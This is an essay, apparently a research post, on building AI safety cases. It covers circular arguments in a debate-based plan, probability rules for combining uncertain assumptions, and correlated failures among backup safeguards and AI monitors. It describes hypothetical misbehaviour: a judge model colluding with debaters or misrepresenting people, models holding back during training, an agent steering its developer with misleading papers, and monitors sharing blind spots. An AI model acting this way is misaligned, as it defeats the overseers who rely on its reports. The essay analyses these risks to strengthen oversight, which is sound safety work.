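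Some circular arguments that something eventually happens are valid. McMillan's *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* gives the example of a processor in which one instruction may need the result of another. Proving that every instruction eventually finishes requires assuming that the instructions supplying its inputs eventually finish. This is legitimate because a supplying instruction always enters the processor at least one time step earlier than the instruction that needs it. In McMillan's method, an engineer draws the claims as a graph, with an arrow from each claim to any claim that relies on it. Every loop must include at least one arrow where the second claim relies on the first only at earlier times.

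We can use the same test on a research plan. Interpretability and the proposals from 2020, for example, may each need results from the other before they can proceed. If so, they are deadlocked like the devices that wait forever. To break the deadlock, somebody has to name a first result that one line of research can produce without the other.

A claim that fails the test may still be true. Namjoshi and Trefler, in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning*, showed that several sound circular rules cannot prove some true claims. An author who can't order the claims in a loop needs another argument for the conclusion.

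### The judge in the debate plan

The debate sketch has a loop worth testing, involving the model that stands in for human judges. Buhl and colleagues worry mainly that this judge might deliberately misrepresent what people would say, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. They suggest testing whether the judge is capable of the deception and planning this would take, but they don't know whether a judge good enough for the job would lack these capabilities. If it has them, they hope the sketch's other measures against scheming will also work on the judge.

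Those measures include exploration guarantees and continued training by debate. Both depend on the reward, which comes from the judge. So if the company relies on debate to keep the judge honest, the argument becomes:

1. The judge is accurate if the measures against scheming work.
2. Those measures work if the reward is accurate.
3. The reward is accurate if the judge is accurate.

**The company could break the loop by training the models in order.** It could train the first judge before any debates take place, test it against people's verdicts, and then freeze it. The debaters would depend on that judge, and a second judge could depend on those debaters, but no model would depend on a later one. The whole chain would still depend on how good the first judge was, and each step would have to preserve accuracy with no loss. The company also couldn't count on a poor judge and poor debaters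 improving each other until both were good, because that is an "eventually" claim and the two could stay poor forever.

**Changing the source of the judge's reward could also remove the circularity.** If training rewards the judge for matching verdicts that people have already given, an exploration guarantee for the judge depends on those people rather than on the debaters. The judge may also have less opportunity to hold back, because its developers show it the right answers, and doing this undid exploration hacking in Jang and colleagues' experiments. But the judge must also rule on questions that no person has answered, and it could behave differently on those.

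**Outside evidence could cover those questions.** After the judge has given its verdicts, staff could choose some at random and have people decide the same questions. If the judge misrepresents people in 1% of cases, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one such case. If the rate is 0.1%, staff need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. A judge that cheats only in a handful of important debates could easily go undetected, so staff should check more of the verdicts that matter most. The judge must not be able to access the software that chooses the sample or predict which verdicts people will check.

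Spot checks would provide support from outside the loop, but only for the claim that the judge imitates people. They would not show that the people are right, which is a separate borrowed guarantee.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has a more basic objection to dividing up a safety argument. *System safety engineering* (2014), a blog post about her book *Engineering a Safer World*, quotes her view that "Safety is a system property, not a component property".

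Her objection goes beyond failures that cross boundaries. Dulac and colleagues note that accidents can happen even when every component is working, because working components can interact in unsafe ways. Abnormal guarantees don't help in these cases, because nothing abnormal has happened. *AVIATE presentation* (2024), a set of slides on the same theme, points out that studying parts separately and combining the results assumes that separating the parts doesn't distort what one is studying.

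An accident of this kind could happen in the debate plan. Over many months, the agent could send back papers that contain no false statements but lead the company towards a poor way of training its next model. The debate protocol, the judge, the checker and the data centre would all have worked as specified. Buhl and colleagues recognise this danger and say that debate on individual papers might miss statements that are misleading but not technically false. They are working on other methods.

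Rushby agrees that safety is a property of the whole system, but he argues that engineers could still build the argument for the whole mostly from arguments about its parts. In his view they can't do it yet because they don't design systems with this in mind, and because their methods for combining arguments leave out things such as interaction through the physical world. If engineers studied only the messages between the engine controller and the reverser, they would never discover that the reverser needs to request idle thrust before it unlatches its doors. They have to model the engine and the doors as well.

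Engineers can also use software to search for missing assumptions. Rushby describes a common safety device in which two identical processors do the same calculation and shut down if their answers differ. An obvious weakness is that both processors could fail and give the same wrong answer. He used a program to look for other ways the device could go wrong, and added an assumption to rule out each one it found. In one surprising case, the part that distributes the input sends a different wrong value to each processor, and the two healthy processors happen to compute the same answer. Engineers can prevent this by having the processors compare their inputs too. The program could find this case only because somebody had included the distributor in the model.

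The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. Dulac and colleagues attribute the safety of air traffic control to deliberate separation: controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit how aircraft pass from one sector to the next, and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. Rushby suspects that systems with too many tight connections will be recognizable by their excessively complicated assumptions and guarantees. A contract that needs pages of conditions may therefore be a sign that the parts should be redesigned or argued for together.

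For AI, this suggests first asking what could go wrong in the whole system, including the company's staff and how they use the agent's work, even if every part did its job. The answers determine which guarantees the modules need. The company can then reasonably divide the argument where something keeps the parts separate, as good security could for the data centre and the outside world. For a debater, a judge and a checker trained from the same model, Rushby's own conditions favour Leveson's approach, and the company should make one argument covering all three.

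## Calculating how doubt adds up when every assumption must hold

Suppose a company has found its borrowed guarantees, written contracts for them and broken any loops. It still has a set of claims that must all be true, and it isn't certain of any of them. How confident it can be in the whole set depends on its confidence in each claim and on how the claims are related.

### The product rule and its limits

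The chance that claims A and B are both true is the chance that A is true, multiplied by the chance that B is true given that A is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

Suppose there are 100 equally likely ways the world might be. If A is true in 90 of them, and B is true in 81 of those 90, then both are true in 81 of the 100, so the probability of both is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. To include a third claim, C, we multiply by P(C | A and B), the probability that C is true given that A and B are, and so on for further claims.

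If the claims are independent, learning that one is true doesn't change the probability of the others, so we can multiply their ordinary probabilities. For example, if five independent claims each have a 0.9 chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 0.59.

Claims in a safety plan are seldom independent, and often nobody knows how they are related, but we can still put limits on the chance that they all hold. Take the 100 worlds again, and suppose that each of the five claims is false in 10 of them. At worst, no two claims are false in the same world, so one claim fails in each of 50 worlds and all five hold in the other 50. At best, all five are false in the same 10 worlds and hold in the other 90. The chance that all five hold is therefore between 0.5 and 0.9. In general, the chance that n claims all hold is at least the sum of their probabilities minus (n − 1), or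 zero if that is negative, and at most the smallest of their probabilities.

If doubt is 1 minus confidence, the probability that every assumption holds is at least 1 minus the sum of the doubts. Five doubts of 0.1 add up to 0.5, so the probability is at least 0.5. The logicians Adams and Levine state the theorem that the doubt in a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of the doubts in its premises. They connect it with the lottery paradox. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, but the thousand doubts of 0.001 add up to 1, and it is certain that the tickets won't all lose.

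| Claims | Confidence in each | All hold: lower limit | All hold: if independent | All hold: upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

When there are few claims and each doubt is small, adding the doubts gives nearly the same answer as assuming the claims are independent. With larger doubts, the answer depends heavily on how the claims are related.

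Positive dependence, where the truth of one claim makes the others more likely, helps when every claim must hold. Suppose two claims each have a probability of 0.9, but both would follow from the same advance in interpretability. If the second claim's probability rises to 0.98 once we know that the first is true, the chance of both is 0.88 instead of 0.81. (For backups this kind of dependence does harm, because they tend to fail together.)

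Negative dependence between assumptions lowers the probability that they all hold. In the debate plan, for example, frequent retraining limits drift but makes an exploration guarantee harder to maintain. A company that increases its confidence in one of these claims could therefore reduce its confidence in the other.

### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

These limits apply to the probability that all the premises are true. The system might still be safe if one premise is false, and a complete estimate of risk has to include that possibility.

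Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered reports that put the chance of some catastrophe at, say, one in a billion. Such a figure is really the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that its argument has only a one in a thousand chance of being unsound, and that the chance of catastrophe if it is unsound is only one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound then contributes a risk of about one in a billion, and the case where it is unsound contributes one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.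 The same applies to a report that calls a catastrophe impossible, since it may contain a mistake.

The rate of serious flaws may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction.

To estimate P(A) more carefully, they split it into the chances that the underlying theory is adequate, that the model is adequate given the theory, and that the calculations are correct. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though the calculations are simple and lives are at stake. The mistake in the prover-estimator preprint shows that specialists make errors in harder mathematics too.

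Extra uncertainty could just as easily lower a middling risk estimate as raise it, but if a report puts the risk at one in a billion, almost any other figure would be higher. The chance of a flaw never reaches zero, but Ord and colleagues argue that adding a second, independent argument makes it less likely that every argument for the conclusion is flawed.

For the debate plan, the formula is useful mainly because it draws attention to P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails. Suppose the chance of serious sabotage is 1 in 10,000 if five borrowed guarantees all hold and 1 in 20 otherwise, and the chance that they all hold is 0.59. (These numbers are invented.) The overall risk is then about 2.1%. Cutting the 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 would lower this by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. If the company instead used only results that people can reproduce without the agent,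 and this cut the 1 in 20 to 1 in 100, the overall risk would fall to about 0.4%. This is a good reason to work on reducing the risk that remains when a plan's guarantees are false.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying probabilities can also make a plan look much worse than it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists many stages an outcome must pass through, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny number.

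His example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage, and so a 2% chance of winning the nomination. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump about 75%.

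The low starting figure may have been reasonable, but Silver should have estimated the probabilities for the later stages by assuming that Trump had already won the earlier ones. Those wins would have shown Silver that Trump was a much stronger candidate than he had thought. Yudkowsky points out that making this adjustment is hard even for people who know the rule, because imagining a surprise changes our minds less than experiencing one.

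He lists two other mistakes. One is to treat a stage as necessary when there are ways around it. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that Silver's sixth stage, a fight at the party convention, didn't happen because Trump had already won enough delegates. The other is that people tend to avoid probabilities near 1. Anyone can therefore make an outcome seem unlikely by dividing it into enough stages, since ten stages at 0.8 each multiply to about 0.11.

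Google's safety plan fails if any one of seven conditions that Dickens lists is false. If each condition has a 0.8 probability and they are independent, the plan has a 0.21 chance of meeting all seven. But learning that progress had been predictable, that there had been enough time to respond, and that Google could tell which capabilities were dangerous would probably make us more optimistic about both the company and the difficulty of the problem. If the probabilities, each conditional on the earlier conditions being met, were 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 and then 0.95 four times, the chance would be about 0.5.

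The product rule is a theorem, and the mistakes are in what people put into it, so Yudkowsky goes too far when he recommends never reasoning in stages. He also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps going well, and that he had left out other routes because they seemed much less likely. One commenter still thought Kaufman had probably adjusted too little, because if people did stay successfully frozen, the likely reason would be that cryonics had become a large and successful field, which would improve the chances of reviving them. Another commenter recalled that the best forecasters in a forecasting project had used multi-stage estimates all the time.

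### Telling the two errors apart

A set of estimates may be too confident because it leaves out ways to fail, or too pessimistic because it underrates later steps. Some checks help to show which:

- **Cross out steps the plan could do without.** If a step fails and the plan still works some other way, multiplying by that step's probability makes the total too low.
- **Estimate the steps in order, assuming that all the earlier ones succeeded.** If no estimate changes, the estimator has probably assumed independence without meaning to.
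- **Judge several steps together.** Someone who gives 0.8 to each of seven independent conditions must give 0.41 to any four of them jointly. If 0.41 seems absurdly low, either the separate figures are too low or the conditions aren't independent. If the separate figures survive scrutiny, the intuition about the four together was too optimistic.
- **Look for the entry that says "something else".** A calculation that comes to 0.97 but allows nothing for a missing hazard or a mistake in the reasoning is too confident.
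- **Compare earlier estimates with what happened.** If four events in a row that someone put at 50% all occur, that is a 1 in 16 result if they were independent, and some reason to raise the remaining figures.

Knowing who chose the steps also helps, because a developer who wants to release a model has a motive to leave some out, while a critic has a motive to add more.

### How Assurance 2.0 assigns confidence

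*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets out a framework for safety cases in which numbers come last. Safety case writers must first make each step deductive, so that the supporting claims, together with any side-claim, guarantee the claim above. They must also search for defeaters and deal with any they find.

Evidence has to do more than fit a claim. It also has to be less likely if the claim is false. One measure of this, for evidence e and claim c, is:

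(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

Strong evidence scores close to 1, useless evidence scores 0, and evidence against the claim scores below 0. Suppose a model's training scores would level off 95% of the time if it were exploring honestly, and 90% of the time if it were holding back. Levelling off would then score only 0.03 as evidence of honest exploration. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer words such as "high" and "low" to exact figures, because the main benefit of scoring is that people have to consider how the evidence would look if they were wrong.

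Once a case has passed these checks, assessors can estimate their confidence in it. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives a method that works upwards from the evidence. If assessors have 0.8 confidence in a supporting claim, 0.9 in the side-claim and 0.95 in the inference, their confidence in the claim these support is the product, 0.684.

When several claims support another claim, the rule for combining their confidences depends on how the supporting claims are related. The table uses the report's example of three supporting claims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

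| Relationship | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Add up the doubts | 0.55 |
| All needed, independent | Multiply the confidences | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the ones before | Multiply the conditional confidences (0.9, 0.89, 0.95) | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate, equal share of the concerns | Take the average | 0.85 |
| One covers everything the others do | Take the highest | 0.9 |
| Each removes concerns in an independent way | Multiply the doubts | 0.997 |

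The results range from 0.55 to 0.997, so the choice of rule can matter more than the estimates. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend the first two rules but no longer do so for general use, because those rules always give a very low figure for the main claim of a large argument and largely ignore how the argument works.

When borrowed guarantees must all hold, though, the conditional product is still the right rule. If nobody can estimate the conditional figures, adding up the doubts is a safe substitute. Switching to a weighted average to avoid a low number would be a mistake. In another of their examples, three claims cover 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, with confidences of 90%, 95% and 80%. The weighted average is 90.5%, but the chance that all three claims are true is at most 80%. The average is closer to the chance that the system handles whichever kind of hazard occurs, which is easier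 to show.

For claims that depend on each other in more complicated ways, they suggest a Bayesian belief network, a diagram in which arrows show which probabilities depend on which. Their example is a program that has passed its tests, where a separate procedure called an oracle judges whether each test result was right. Using numbers they acknowledge are made up, they calculate that faulty software passes 33% of the time, largely because the oracle is poor. Checking beforehand that the specification is testable, which makes a good oracle more likely, reduces this to 13%. The judge model in the debate plan has a similar role to the oracle, and an ordinary argument diagram wouldn't show how many of the other results depend on it.

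### Trying it on a frontier AI safety case

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied the older Assurance 2.0 rules to an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They worked through one small part of it, the claim that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. It had three supporting claims:

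1. Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day.
2. Staff update the safety case within five days of detection.
3. The developer takes the system offline within one day of the safety case's main claim becoming false.

With illustrative confidences of 48%, 81% and 56% in these claims, multiplying gave an overall confidence of about 20%, while adding up the doubts gave zero. Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95% confidence in this part of the argument. It had seven components, counting the evidence and the side-claims, so each needed about 99.3%. They thought any one component would be extremely difficult to get to that level, and the full safety case is much larger.

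(Their paper describes the sum of doubts as assuming independent claims. It needs no such assumption, and it is exact when no two claims can be false together.)

The newer rules don't make this argument any stronger. Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the example and concluded that the estimates were already conditional, since each claim describes what happens once the previous step has succeeded. The product, 21.8%, is therefore exact.

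This figure is exact only as the probability that all three claims hold. The developer could also meet the seven-day limit by taking two days to detect an attack and three to update the safety case. Barrett and colleagues mention that finishing one step early leaves more time for the next. The probability of meeting the seven-day limit should therefore be somewhat higher, and treating all three deadlines as necessary is a small case of the multiple-stage fallacy.

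They also tried to make the inputs less subjective by using a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, read one another's reasons and revise. They used language models as the experts. On a selection of forecasting questions, the models were better calibrated than predictions from the forecasting site Metaculus. For the cyber safety case, the models estimated the chance that each of eight defeaters was a real problem. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%. The eighth, for the defeater that a model might scheme and get around fine-tuning, was 19%. Ten runs gave similar answers, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points.

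This shows that the procedure is fairly repeatable. It gives much less reason to think 19% is right, because forecasters can't check their record on scheming as they can for elections or product launches.

### NASA's counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods of this kind for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Most of the inventors had supported their method with a single example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, changed the inputs, and got implausible answers from nine of the methods. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and one had an example that was unsuitable for the test.

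One method combined 90% confidence that a system had eliminated its hazards with 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete, and calculated 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway cut the confidence in the list to 0.1%, the result fell only to 86.4%, which is too high for someone who is almost certain that the list has gaps.

Another method let supporting evidence hide counterevidence. In an argument covering 21 hazards, changing the evidence about one hazard from strong support to strong counterevidence lowered the overall score only from 0.80 to 0.77. The score then dropped to 0.08 when 19 of the well-supported hazards were described as a single hazard, although neither the system nor what anyone knew about it had changed.

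Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these results because assessors check the logic first. An argument whose hazard list is almost certainly incomplete would fail that check, so nobody would calculate a number for it. Their method also multiplies by confidence in the list. In the hazard example, 85% confidence in the list gives 76.5% confidence in safety, and 99.9% gives 89.9%.

This answers the first counterexample well, but the second less well. They accept that their calculations are also not very sensitive to one weak claim among many, and rely on the logical check to catch it. Suppose 19 hazard claims have 95% confidence and an assessor lets through one with 60%. The average is 93%, so only someone who looks at the individual figures will see the weak claim.

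Their reply also does not answer Graydon and Holloway's main complaint, that nobody has shown such numbers to be accurate enough for deciding whether to use a critical system. Graydon and Holloway suggest testing whether different assessors reach similar figures, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system produce similar figures, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Repeatability alone would be weak evidence of accuracy, since a method that always gave "medium" would be perfectly repeatable.

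### Numbers for a premise with no track record

The exploration guarantee is a premise of this kind. Any probability assigned to it is a judgement, and writing it as 0.37 makes it look better founded than it is. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers had serious doubts about its seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

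However, people still have to judge the risk even if they leave out the numbers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the *Challenger* engineers, like people assessing AI risk, had no large statistical trials to draw on. Someone still had to decide whether to launch. When every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, rough expert estimates may be all there is to go on.

Rough numbers are most useful for comparisons. According to SRI's *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, slides about software for Assurance 2.0, assessors can use the calculated doubt to track weak parts, compare arguments and assess the remaining risks, but they shouldn't use it to make the overall decision.

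Suppose a plan needs five claims to hold. Four have conditional probabilities of 0.9, and assessors can say only that the fifth, the exploration guarantee, is between 0.2 and 0.7. The chance that all five hold is then between 0.13 and 0.46. If the company raises the other four to 0.99, the range becomes 0.19 to 0.67. Even if those four were certain, the chance couldn't exceed 0.7. Better work on them therefore can't make the plan reliable, wherever in its range the exploration figure falls.

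Assessors can also work backwards from the overall confidence required, as Barrett and colleagues did. If the company wants 95% confidence that all five claims hold, it needs at least 95% confidence in the exploration guarantee, even if the other four claims are certain. Assessors who couldn't defend a choice between 20% and 70% for that guarantee can often still agree that the evidence doesn't come close to supporting 95%.

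If the company has to decide anyway, it can put the range into the formula from Ord and colleagues. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend a version of this formula, taken from nuclear safety guidance. Suppose again that the chance of serious sabotage is 1 in 20 if any guarantee fails and negligible otherwise. If the chance that all five guarantees hold is between 0.13 and 0.46, the risk is between 2.7% and 4.3%. The company's uncertainty about exploration matters less here than the 1 in 20, so it should ask its assessors how they arrived at that figure.

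## Checking whether backup safeguards would fail together

When a plan relies on a guarantee that nobody can support well, an obvious remedy is to add a backup that doesn't need it. Barrett and colleagues, whose chain of claims supported little confidence, suggested that a safety case might do better if several diverse arguments supported the same claim. Engineers call this approach defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that a system stays safe even if some of them fail. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards tend to fail at the same time.

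### How much a backup adds

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe the two extremes of how correlated safeguard failures can be. A developer could rely on one safeguard that fails one time in a hundred, or on ten that each fail one time in ten. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together one time in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, they all fail together one time in ten, which is ten times as often as the single safeguard fails.

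Real safeguards usually fall somewhere in between, often because they share an assumption. Suppose two safeguards each fail with probability 0.1, and an assumption with a 0.05 chance of being false would defeat both. When the assumption is true, each safeguard still has some chance q of failing for reasons of its own. Since each fails with probability 0.1 overall:

0.05 + 0.95 × q = 0.1, so q ≈ 0.053

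P(both fail) = 0.05 + 0.95 × q² ≈ 0.053

The two answers match only because of the numbers chosen. If the safeguards were independent, they would both fail with probability 0.01, so the shared assumption makes joint failure about five times as likely. A third safeguard that shares the assumption lowers the probability that they all fail to 0.0501, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.05.

The developer could do better by checking the assumption more carefully. Lowering its chance of being false from 0.05 to 0.01 would cut the chance of joint failure to about 0.013. Adding a third safeguard that doesn't need the assumption would also help. Even one that failed half the time, independently of the others, would by itself halve the risk to 0.026. Dung and Mai similarly think research funding should often favour techniques with unusual weaknesses over more reliable techniques with common ones.

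By contrast, a shared assumption helps when a plan needs every part to work. In this example, it raises the chance that both safeguards work from 0.81 to 0.853.

### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai went on to ask which failure modes the main alignment techniques have in common. A failure mode is a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. Four of their seven techniques are learning from human feedback, weak-to-strong generalisation, debate and iterated amplification. The others are:

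- Learning from AI feedback, in which a model grades another model's outputs against written principles.
- Representation engineering, in which researchers find patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them.
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions, but have no goals of its own.

They considered seven conditions that might defeat many techniques at once:

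- Cost: developers can't or won't accept the expense or the loss of performance.
- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: models start pretending to be aligned early in training.
- Collusion: AI systems work together against the people overseeing them.
- Emergent misalignment: training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
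- Evaluation: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Generalisation: a model that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

The table gives their ratings. "Prone" means the condition is a failure mode for the technique, a dash means it isn't, and a question mark means they weren't sure.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
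|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | – | Prone | Prone | – | Prone | Prone | Prone |
| AI feedback | – | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | – | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone |
| Debate | ? | Prone | – | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone |
| Representation engineering | – | – | Prone | – | – | – | Prone |
| Scientist AI | Prone | ? | – | ? | – | – | – |
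| Iterated amplification | Prone | – | – | – | – | – | Prone |

These ratings are Dung and Mai's own judgements, based on the literature. They didn't measure anything, and they call the analysis highly exploratory.

The three cheapest techniques, at the top of the table, have almost the same ratings. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are rated identically, and human feedback differs only because it involves no second AI system to collude with. Dung and Mai attribute the similarity to the fact that all three techniques adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities, and all three need evaluation to be easier than doing the task. Early deception might defeat all three, even though a developer who used them could say that the model had three layers of protection.

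The table doesn't always match the text of the paper. The table doesn't list deception or collusion as failure modes of iterated amplification, but Dung and Mai write in the text that it may be prone to both, since the AI systems working on different parts of a task could deceive people or collude. Their discussion is consistent with the text, because they name only debate and Scientist AI as exceptions to the danger of early deception. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two, which weakens their recommendation because they recommend it for having so few.

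There are two smaller mismatches. In the text, Dung and Mai treat very high capability as a definite failure mode for Scientist AI, because even a system that only answers questions might manipulate people, but their table has a question mark. They also write that representation engineering avoids debate's problem with generalisation, but elsewhere they call generalisation one of representation engineering's key failure modes.

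The second mismatch affects the paper's most practical proposal, to combine debate with representation engineering. According to the table, debate covers representation engineering's weakness to deception, while representation engineering covers debate's weaknesses to high capability, collusion, emergent misalignment and difficult evaluation. But both are prone to bad generalisation, so it acts like the shared assumption in the example above. In each of the five conditions where they differ, only one technique is still dependable, so the developer has one layer of protection instead of two.

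Debate's good rating for deception also looks generous to me. Dung and Mai base it on theorems showing that honest strategies can win, but whether training finds those strategies still depends on the missing exploration guarantee. If we count debate as prone to deception, neither it nor representation engineering dependably protects against deception. The two techniques may also be hard to combine, because debate assumes that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, whereas developers apply representation engineering after the model has acquired its abilities.

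Two techniques marked "prone" in the same column will not necessarily fail together. The mark means only that each has a non-negligible chance of failing in that condition, and one might catch a deceptive model that the other misses. The table is more useful as a list of possible common causes, which are single conditions that could make several safeguards fail at once. Someone still has to find out how often that happens.

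### Programs written separately

Some software engineers proposed having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions, and using the majority output. This would be very reliable if the versions failed independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the classic test of whether they do.

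Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After passing 200 tests, every program ran on the same million random inputs. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

The paper's statistics imply that if the failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

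The students' shared teaching doesn't seem to explain this, because the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all affected programs from both universities. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. For instance, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle between them was zero, forgetting that it could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that they are useless.

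Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. Five coding tools running 23 models produced 48 usable programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Changing the tool or the language didn't remove the overlap. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake of drawing a circle through three points when the specification needed the smallest circle containing them.

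Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But more than half of all the single-program failures came from one very bad program, which two better ones could outvote. The failures that remained after voting came from the shared mistake, which was much harder to outvote. About 68% of the possible groups of three never failed, while those that did averaged about 416 failures, and the worst had 419.

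### Language models that make the same mistakes

A company might hope that models from different developers would fail more independently. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. The rate was 60% among 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the rates were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after accounting for a shared developer or design.

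Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, using a similarity measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also had nine models judge whether other models' answers were correct. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. The effect shrank but remained after they controlled for the judged model's accuracy.

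This is a particular problem for AI oversight because nobody notices when two models give the same wrong answer. Different wrong answers would warn people that something is wrong, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out. The more capable models that a company would most like to use as monitors may also be the most likely to share the blind spots of the model they monitor.

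Voting among many models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

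Comparing safeguards in pairs can also miss the risk that all of them fail together. Suppose three safeguards each fail in 100 out of 1,000 equally likely situations, and each pair fails together in 10. Every pair then looks independent, since 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. But these figures are consistent with all three failing together in 10 situations, if the 10 are the same for every pair, or in none, if each pair has a different 10.

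Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were all wrong on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. Estimates based on pairwise correlations had predicted 2.1% to 2.3%. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Even with that uncertainty, counting how often all the safeguards fail together is sound practice.

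These studies mostly concern questions with known answers. They give good reason not to assume that two models are independent, but they don't show how often two monitors would miss the same act of sabotage.

### Looking for common causes

In a common-cause analysis, engineers look for single events that could disable several safeguards. They list what each safeguard needs to work, such as power, sensors, software, maintenance staff and assumptions about the environment. Anything that appears on two lists is a possible common cause. They can then remove that shared need, give each safeguard its own supply, or stop treating the safeguards as independent.

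The Ariane 5 rocket had two identical guidance units, one as a backup. *Can Certification Be Made More Scientific?* (Rushby, 2006) describes how one unit failed because the rocket's sideways speed was too large, and the flight computer switched to the other, which had already failed for the same reason. The designers had assumed that only random hardware faults would cause such failures, and two of those at once would have been very unlikely. An identical backup protects well against worn-out parts but hardly at all against design mistakes, so counting the two units as separate safeguards would have overstated the protection they gave.

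Engineers often put a number on common causes with the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that come from causes that would also disable its backup. If each of two components fails with probability p, then approximately:

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

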